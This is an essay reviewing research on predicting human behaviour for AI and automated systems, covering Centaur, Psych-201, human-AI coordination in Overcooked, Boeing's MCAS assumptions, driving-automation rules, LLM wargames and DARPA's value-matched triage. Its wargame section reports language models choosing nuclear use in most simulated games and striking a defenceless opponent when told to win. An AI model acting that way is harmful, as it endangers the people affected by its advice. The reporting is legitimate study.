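|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options, where the closest training task had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
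| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The specialised model's 38% is barely better than guessing among three options. The researchers had fitted it to the two-option task, and it didn't transfer well.

Predicting the next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model can see what the participant has already done. When Centaur simulated whole sessions of one learning task, continuing from its own choices, it scored 54.1 on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial player whose moves had matching statistics. The gap suggests that Centaur had learned something specific to human behaviour. People in the original experiment had also found the artificial player harder to predict.

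### What Centaur's critics found

Centaur could also have learned shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. It beat them on two when they deleted everything except the participant's key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

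The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys. A good forecaster would conclude that this person was ignoring the instruction and would ignore it too. A reader can also work out many tasks from a record of someone doing them. The key-press result is harder to dismiss, but it is partly due to a weak comparison, because the specialised models used the same settings for every participant, whereas Centaur could learn one person's habits during the session. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

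A broader test gives more support to Centaur's approach. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They then replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices with generic placeholders, but kept the past choices and the layout of the text. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance. So past choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy. Some of the loss may have come from the placeholders themselves, since the models weren't trained on text like that.

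Another criticism, made by Bowers and colleagues (2025) in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, is that Centaur lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. For example, a person who hears fifty digits will forget most of them, while a language model can access every digit in its prompt. A model might learn how often people forget in a typical experiment without learning that they forget more as the list grows. That would be a serious fault in a model of medics, who may have to keep track of five casualties on one day and fifty on another.

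*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that interpreting Centaur's performance requires examining its training data carefully. This makes tests on unfamiliar experiments useful, and a larger dataset, Psych-201, now provides more of them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks outside Centaur's training data, fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen score from Centaur would beat one from the untuned model about 58% of the time.

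This is good evidence that Centaur learned more than the quirks of 160 experiments. It doesn't rule out shortcuts that work in many experiments, such as predicting that people will repeat their earlier choices, and the test doesn't check whether Centaur has human limits. Centaur's developers ran the test, and Psych-201 includes several experiments they had already used to test Centaur in 2025.

Oh and Gobet found less reliable transfer with their smaller models. All fourteen beat the best untuned model at predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on eighteen experiments from Psych-201. Larger models transferred better, which favours Centaur, since it has five times as many parameters as the largest of the fourteen. Still, a developer who wants to predict decisions in a field with few experiments can't assume that accuracy on Psych-101 will carry over.

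### Assistants predict people slightly worse

Psych-201 contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Its main purpose was to find out which language models predict people best. Binz and colleagues compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models. The base models predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. At 0.14, a randomly chosen score from a base model would beat one from its reasoning counterpart about 54% of the time, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Post-training therefore made models consistently but only slightly worse at predicting what people do.

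However, the gap has grown in newer models. In Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the effect of instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period.

After post-training, models' top answers matched people's responses less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation for their lower scores. Overconfidence alone would lower the scores by putting too much probability on the top answers, without changing which answers came top. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

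Post-training can make a model less like a human, even though it usually relies partly on human preferences. Annotators may well prefer an answer that is more careful than one they would have written themselves.

### Models expect people to be rational, and so do people

A model can also mispredict people's choices by overestimating how rational they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to predict people's choices on the gambles that Peterson and colleagues had collected. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.61.

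When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning first, its predictions were less tied to expected value, but it sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. When GPT-4o was asked what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

The correlations show that the models greatly overestimated how much people care about expected value. But these figures don't measure how irrational people are. Someone who dislikes risk can choose a guaranteed $100 over a 50% chance of $210, which has a higher expected value, and still follow expected utility theory.

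People make a similar mistake about each other. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are. Liu and colleagues also reused a 2017 experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets to get it, for instance, suggests a strong liking. The participants' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that infers preferences from choices by assuming noisy rationality. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants', which fell to 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

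Noisy rationality therefore seems to describe how people interpret one another better than it describes how they choose. This adds to the doubts about tests like the one by Evans and colleagues, which compared a learner's inferences with people's.

Liu and colleagues propose separating two aims that developers tend to merge: matching how people behave and matching how people expect a sensible agent to behave. A simulated patient for training doctors should have human shortcuts and lapses, but a system that advises those doctors should not. They suspect, but did not test, that RLHF pushes models towards people's expectations, while training on human-written text pushes them towards people's actual behaviour.

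All the models in that study date from 2024. The closest evidence about newer models is the widening gap between Qwen's base and post-trained models, which suggests that the problem persists. The comparison is indirect because Psych-201 measures the probability a model gives to each response, not a forecast in words. It also covers only open models, not the leading commercial assistants. But since newer base models predict people better than older ones, greater capability doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

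### Predicting one particular person

Developers often try to tailor a model's predictions to an individual by describing that person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, a dataset that includes details such as participants' age, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnosis and questionnaire results. They put these details before the transcript as a short interview. The details made almost no difference (effect sizes ranged from −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

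The models already had the person's earlier choices in the session, which may have provided most of the information that the details would have added. A description might help more when there are no earlier choices. But the result also fits Frey and colleagues' finding that people's descriptions of their attitude to risk barely correlate with their behaviour in risk tasks. If someone's questionnaire answers are a poor predictor of their choices, adding those answers to a prompt can't help much.

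Some researchers build a "digital twin", an AI agent modelled on a particular person that answers questions in their place. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, *Science News*, September 2026) describes a new study which found that these twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent. Twins could still be useful for estimating what a large group thinks, because errors about individuals can cancel out. But this doesn't help a system that has to act for one patient, or a crisis simulation in which a language model stands in for a particular leader.

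### Language models' own biases

Language models make their own choices as well as predicting other people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic psychology questions to models from four companies. In one question, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In a paired question, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second.

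On six questions about preferences like this one, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the majority of people on one question, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four. On ten questions about beliefs, where statistics gives a correct answer, larger and newer models gave less human-like answers and more correct ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

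The results on preferences seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose more capable models gave answers closer to expected value. One possible reason is that the preference questions are famous, so a larger model may have been trained on people's usual answers to them, while Liu and colleagues' gambles were much less familiar. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes answers about preferences more human-like, but instruction-trained models were worse at predicting people in Psych-201, which gives some reason to doubt that. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and six questions are too few to establish a trend for current ones.

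The researchers also tried to remove the biases by telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility. This made its answers modestly more rational, but adding further useful information to the instruction didn't reduce the biases. Such biases could affect methods like the one Horter and colleagues tested, in which a language model judges whether people's choices are biased.

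### Why accurate prediction isn't enough

As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, even a perfect prediction of behaviour doesn't reveal people's goals. Centaur could in principle help, because its training data includes instructions telling participants what to aim for. Suppose a developer describes two possible goals in the prompt and uses Centaur to estimate how likely a person's choices would be under each. If the estimates are 60% for someone who wants points and 20% for someone who wants to finish quickly, the choices favour the first goal by three to one.

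This works only if the model's predictions depend on the stated goal. If the model gives the same probability in both cases, the learner can't infer anything about the goal, however accurate the forecasts are. That makes Liu and Ding's results more worrying for inferring goals than for predicting behaviour. People may also pursue an assigned goal differently from their own, which is a concern for calibrating β too.

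Knowing someone's goals from the instructions makes it possible to recognise some mistakes, but a model that predicts choices doesn't identify them. In some of the pairs of gambles in Peterson and colleagues' data, every outcome of one gamble was worse than every outcome of the other, and their mixture model learned how often people pick the worse one. It also learned a curve on which losses count for more than gains. Nearly everyone would call picking the worse gamble a mistake, while people disagree about whether giving losses more weight is one, and the model's accuracy is not evidence either way. Peterson and colleagues call their theory descriptive and say that turning it into a normative one will take human ingenuity.

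Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory of how people choose between two products after reading four experts' ratings. They found that people combine two shortcuts, counting the positive ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. The new theory fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. To see whether these shortcuts lead to mistakes, suppose that the experts judge independently and are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. If the best expert favours product A and the other three favour B, then B has about a 61% chance of being the better product, so a customer who follows the best expert has probably chosen the worse one. But this conclusion depends on how accurate the experts are and on the customer wanting the better product, and the theory of how customers choose includes neither.

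A very good predictor would still help researchers study biases. In the asthma example, it could predict how many medics would treat casualty A first if the word "asthma" were missing from the chart, so they could measure the word's influence without running a new experiment. They would have to find out what was wrong with the patient to tell whether that influence was a mistake.

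## What happens when safety depends on an assumed human response?

A system that interacts with people can have the right goal and still fail because it expects the wrong behaviour from them. How much this matters depends on whether the people are opponents or partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games in which a machine moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the machine picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the machine aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, but the person makes a mistake and both get 1 point, the worst outcome in the game.

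A human's mistakes can only help a machine that plans for a perfect opponent, but they can make it lose everything if it plans for a perfect partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the first point explains why self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself, produced programs that could beat experts at games such as Go without having played a human before. They expected self-play to work much less well for cooperation.

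### Sharing a kitchen with a machine

They tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Each of the five kitchens had a different difficulty. In one, the players had so little room that they easily collided, and in another, neither player could make and serve a soup alone.

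The researchers trained three agents for each kitchen. One practised with copies of itself, another with a small population of other agents, and the third with a model of human play. They built this model by imitation learning from half of about 16 recorded games between pairs of people. They used the other half to build a second human model, which served as a simulated partner in the tests.

The first two agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the simulated human they struggled to match a plain imitator. The agent trained with a human model did much better. The simulated human's clumsiness doesn't fully explain the gap, because an agent trained with that same partner scored far higher than the self-play agents.

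Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The human-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all five, its advantage was statistically significant against the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < 0.01). But the researchers had excluded 41 games, some because the recordings were faulty and many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). Some people will also test an agent's limits in real use, so the weaker result may better predict how it would perform there.

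The self-play agents failed because they had learned habits that only their copies shared. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and waited for the person to empty it while the person was filling the other. Some people learned to work around these habits, and Carroll and colleagues think this is why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

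The crude human model was useful, but the agent's advantage disappeared in the two kitchens where the model was worst. Relying on an exact forecast was riskier still. In two kitchens, the researchers tried an agent that planned every step around its partner's predicted moves. It did well when it knew the simulated partner's exact policy, but when it used the other human model, the two players often got stuck in a loop and delivered few soups or none. The researchers had removed randomness from both players' behaviour to make planning feasible, so they could not break out of the loop by chance.

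### Practising with many kinds of partner

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have helped by exposing its partner to more situations, whether or not it resembled a human. They thought this unlikely, but later work gave it some support. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind introduced fictitious co-play, in which an agent practises with a pool of self-play agents saved at different stages of training, from beginners to experts. The method used no human data, yet in a study with 114 people its agents did better than agents trained with a human model.

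Those practice partners varied in skill and habits, but they all had the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how cooperation can fail when a person's goal is different. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions might make only tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play still adds onions, producing mixed soups that earn nothing. The paper argues that some practice partners should have preferences that look like mistakes under the game's scoring.

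*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only the paper's own agent, CoMeDi, beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (*p* = 0.045). This is a narrow result from a small study. The researchers also examined 5,000 situations from CoMeDi's games with people and found that only 2,349 clearly matched one particular convention. An agent that assumed people play in a single way would therefore have been poorly prepared for much of what they did. *CooT* (2025) goes further with an agent designed to adjust to a new partner during play.

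### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In conventional automation, the model of human behaviour may be only a few sentences in a safety assessment. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS. When a sensor measured too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

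In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights shortly after take-off, one operated by Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing had followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, in assuming that pilots would:

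- readily recognise an unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, without needing a special procedure;
- need no exceptional skill or strength to do so;
- act immediately to relieve the force on the control column;
- follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The guidance said "immediate" without giving a time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had relied on a four-second reaction time, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

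Boeing had tested pilots' responses, but under easier conditions than the crews later faced. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not include the sensor fault that could cause that movement. On the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' ability to recognise the problem and choose the right procedure.

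Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed. The captain of that earlier flight switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned, then completed the flight using manual controls. The crew on the flight that crashed countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes but didn't fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew did switch the motor off, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

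The assumptions mattered because they determined how reliable the rest of the system had to be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". FAA guidance allowed a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Suppose a failure occurs at the highest rate allowed for a major one, and becomes catastrophic if the crew doesn't respond correctly:

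rate of disaster = rate of failure × probability that the crew responds wrongly

To keep disasters to one per billion hours, crews could respond wrongly to no more than one in 10,000 failures. If they responded wrongly to one in 100, disasters would be 100 times more frequent than that limit. A few simulator sessions can't show that crews make errors this rarely, even if the sessions include every alert.

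The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said the FAA should require Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about pilots in light of every alert they might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should also require this for other large aircraft and notify foreign regulators. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and make them part of certification. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Finally, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then require such systems.

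When the NTSB published the recommendations, it stressed that it was not analysing the accident pilots' actions. Even if an inquiry had found that the pilots made mistakes, the safety assessment's assumption that they would not make any would still have been wrong.

### Drivers who always pay attention

Regulators of automated driving have put numbers on their human model. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision, took effect in 2021. It includes a model of a competent, careful driver whose lane another car is entering:

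| What the model driver does | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Judges the risk, once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways | 0.4 seconds |
| Begins to brake | 0.75 seconds |
| Builds up to hard braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity | 0.6 seconds |

If the other car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) more slowly, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts to brake, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and by 3.9 metres after that. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. The model serves as a benchmark for which collisions an automated car must avoid. If the model driver took one second longer to react, the necessary gap would be 31 metres, and automated cars would no longer have to avoid many of the collisions they must avoid now.

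In 2022 Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, published a reference model called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, so a car that swerves suddenly produces a different response time from one that drifts slowly across the line. Waymo's researchers fitted these response times to recordings of crashes and near-crashes. In Waymo's simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

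Both models deliberately describe an idealised driver. Real drivers are sometimes tired, drunk or looking at their phones, so software that does better than an attentive driver in the same situations probably also does better than the average one. This makes the idealised driver a cautious benchmark, but it would be reckless to use it to predict what people will do, because a car that relied on others to brake after 1.15 seconds would hit those who didn't. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were predictions of this kind.

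### How long drivers take to resume control

Many automated cars still rely on the person in the driver's seat to take over when the system reaches its limits. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long this takes, most of them in simulators. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but individual experiments averaged anywhere from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and responded faster when the situation was more urgent. A designer therefore cannot assume that one takeover time will hold in every situation.

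People also differ widely in how quickly they respond. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the participants took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed that Regulation 157 now allows, a car travels about 100 metres in 2.7 seconds and over 900 metres in 26. A system designed for the average driver would often hand over too late. These times measure only when people take the controls. Someone who has just looked up from a film may start steering before they understand the traffic.

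Regulation 157 partly allows for this. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had no such fallback. Its developer, Uber, had disabled emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a human operator to intervene, but hadn't designed the system to alert her. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Automation can make people less likely to respond, because someone who rarely has to intervene has less reason to keep watching.

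### Language models as stand-ins for leaders

Military planners have long used wargames to find out how people might react in a crisis. Language models could play many more games than people can at much lower cost. But when planners use a model to predict how a foreign leader would respond to a threat, their plan is safe only if the leader responds as predicted.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame. The 214 human players, who had backgrounds in national security, formed 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a simulated confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game by writing a discussion among the players and choosing from the same 21 actions.

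GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Here, "about as often" means that the difference was not statistically significant. This is a weak test with so few teams, because for an action that half the teams chose, a gap of up to roughly 18 percentage points could still be non-significant. Even so, the models differed from the experts in ways that could matter in a crisis. After a restrained first move, human teams made an aggressive second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

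The models were also poor at representing particular people. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the team's choices. Lamparth and colleagues mention that the US military had earlier tried replacing human players with computer models, and that this made play more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons.

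All three models are now old, but the newer tests leave out the human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. Each turn, each side privately predicted the other's move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

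Payne calls these rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. But real leaders were not playing a game that one side had to win, and nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons in this game. Payne also describes the models in the 2024 study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but that study's results were mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the human teams' level of aggression when they simulated a discussion first, while GPT-4o became more aggressive than the human teams as its discussions grew longer.

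Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. The average rate of these choices was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

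*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single move in a board game. The models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk, and were told to win. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched 93% of the time if told to reason in English but 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most cases whatever the language. None of these tests had human participants.

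GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 tests, so its results show how much depends on the set-up:

| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with options from no escalation to nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless opponent, with instructions to win | 93–100% of answers |

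People's behaviour would probably vary across these situations too, so the variation alone doesn't make the model a poor stand-in for a leader. But without human players, we can't tell which of the model's changes people would share.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that calls to restrict such models are premature because users can easily make them more restrained. In a wargame played by a small model, Mistral-7B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%, and telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57%. These adjustments are useful for a planner who wants cautious suggestions, although the researchers tested only one model and didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims. The adjustments do little for a planner who wants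 to predict an adversary, because if fewer than 50 words of instructions can halve the escalation, the planner has to know which version of the model resembles that adversary.

### Why real nuclear decisions can't settle it

Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers because even experts can disagree starkly, so a baseline would need a wide range of people. They recommend that future studies collect one, but it would show what experts choose on a questionnaire, which may differ from what a leader would do with a few minutes to decide and millions of lives at stake.

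There are too few real decisions to show how often leaders would use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The United States used them twice in August 1945, when no other country had them, and nobody has used them in war since. Suppose there have been 30 crises since then in which a leader might seriously have considered it. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 2% of such crises, there would still be a 55% chance of no use in any of the 30. At a rate of 9.5%, the chance would be 5%. We therefore can't use the historical record to tell whether a model that launches in 0.1% of crises is closer to human behaviour than one that launches in 2%, although the difference would matter enormously to anyone relying on the model.

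This calculation is generous because it treats the crises as independent and alike. They involved different leaders, weapons and information, and each leader's decision affected what later leaders expected. Many records remain secret, and leaders' public statements are weak evidence because deterrence gives them a reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Researchers can't rerun a crisis with one detail changed, and they have no natural experiment like the random assignment of bail cases to lenient and strict judges.

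Some of the most important decisions people have made were not what a system's designers expected. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass on such warnings, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A model trained on Soviet procedures and drills would have predicted that he would report an attack.

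## What can serve as the standard when no choice is agreed to be right?

Stanislav Petrov turned out to be right, because no missiles arrived. If a medic treats the bystander before the thief, later events won't show whether that was right, as they did for Petrov. Even if both patients survive, people will still disagree about whether blame should count. Recorded outcomes exposed errors that judges share in bail decisions, but they can't settle a case like this.

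A developer could instead judge a system by how a particular expert decides, what people would choose without their biases, or the duties of a role such as a doctor's. The developer could also leave the system unsure of the goal and have it defer to a person.

### A chosen expert's way of deciding

In the Moment, the American research programme on triage mentioned earlier, uses trusted experts as the standard. Those experts often disagree about the right answer, so an error rate can't show whether a system is fit for use. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals, therefore asks for ways to measure how trusted people decide and for systems that decide the same way. In one of its examples, soldiers with little medical training use a system modelled on a group of experienced triage experts. In another, developers tune a system to the senior surgeon in charge of a field hospital,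 who would probably have to answer for its decisions.

For groups, DARPA borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumour ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's boundary falls within the range of theirs. If the radiologists' measurements of a tumour run from 18 to 24 millimetres, an algorithm passes if it measures 21 and fails if it measures 40. This test is harder to apply to triage. If half the experts consider only severity and half give great weight to blame, a system that gives blame moderate weight falls within the range but decides like none of them. The range also depends heavily on who is in the group, and in its call DARPA expected only about three to five experts for the evaluations.

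To find out how someone decides, researchers ask them about a series of hard cases and score the answers on particular attributes. McVay and colleagues, who evaluated the programme, used four: the tendencies to favour blameless patients (merit focus), to favour members of one's own unit (affiliation focus), to put one's own safety first when triage is dangerous (personal safety), and to look for more casualties instead of treating those already found (search or stay).

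Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how one contractor's system uses such scores. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the target, which is the medic's score. If a medic scores 0.8 on merit focus, and the language model rates treating the bystander first at 0.9 and treating the thief first at 0.1, the system picks treating the bystander first. In Hu and colleagues' triage dataset, the "correct" choice is the one that matches the target, so the same choice can be correct for one medic and incorrect for another.

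McVay and colleagues tested matched systems on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions made by a well-matched system, a badly matched one and a baseline that hadn't been tuned to anyone. When participants had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. But their trust ratings correlated only weakly with how well a system matched them (0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once), so matching accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

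These results are compatible. Some people rate every system high and others rate every system low, which weakens the correlation but doesn't affect a choice between two systems. Even a slight preference can decide such a choice every time. The 85% also depends on the alternative. The programme originally planned to include a human triage professional as a control, which would be a more demanding comparison than an untuned machine.

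Earlier tests were less consistent. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) examined how much people prioritise saving the most lives and patients' later quality of life. In a study with 32 participants, matching didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute. In the next study, matching on the number of lives did predict trust, but matching on quality of life did so only after the researchers devised a new scoring method and recalculated the results. The original scores may well have been poor, since the researchers estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario but had cut each scenario to six. However, a positive result is easier to find if researchers can change the scoring afterwards. The later results with military staff give some support to the general idea, although they concern different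 attributes.

### Does trust show that a decision is right?

DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states the programme's hypothesis that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to systems that can be matched to them individually. It adds, "We need to understand what to align to." The experiments test whether people trust a system that decides as they do, not whether the people or the system decide well.

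A medic with an affiliation focus, who favours their own unit, will presumably be more willing to delegate to a system that does the same. In the British trial that Dstl describes, the casualties in these cases had comparable injuries, so this preference broke no clear rule about medical urgency. A system that favoured the medic's unit over an enemy soldier with worse injuries would violate the Geneva Convention, but the medic might trust it more for doing so.

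People also seem to trust a system that agrees with them when they lack the expertise to judge it. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave simulated triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training. When the AI's choice matched the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 87% higher. Liu and Moore (2025) found that trust in an AI's verdicts depended partly on people's general attitude to AI and on their existing political and moral beliefs. A medic misled by the word "asthma" would probably trust a system that makes the same mistake, so trust ratings would not reveal it.

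One reasonable defence of the programme is that people delegate to one another in much the same way. A surgeon going off duty wants a deputy who will decide as the surgeon would, and can't demand proof that every decision will be right. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) accordingly focuses on traits such as risk tolerance, rule following and values, rather than error rates. I find this defence convincing when the surgeon has legitimate authority and the decision is a matter of discretion. But it doesn't establish which surgeon a developer should choose or which of the surgeon's habits to copy. A developer who copies a surgeon's risk tolerance but not the surgeon's favouritism towards their own unit must be using some other standard to decide which traits to copy.

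The programme's second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned for it to cover mass-casualty triage, but Kitware describes it as an expansion into cyber security, where decisions trade off confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, disconnecting a hospital's server may keep an intruder from reading patients' records, but it also prevents doctors from using them.

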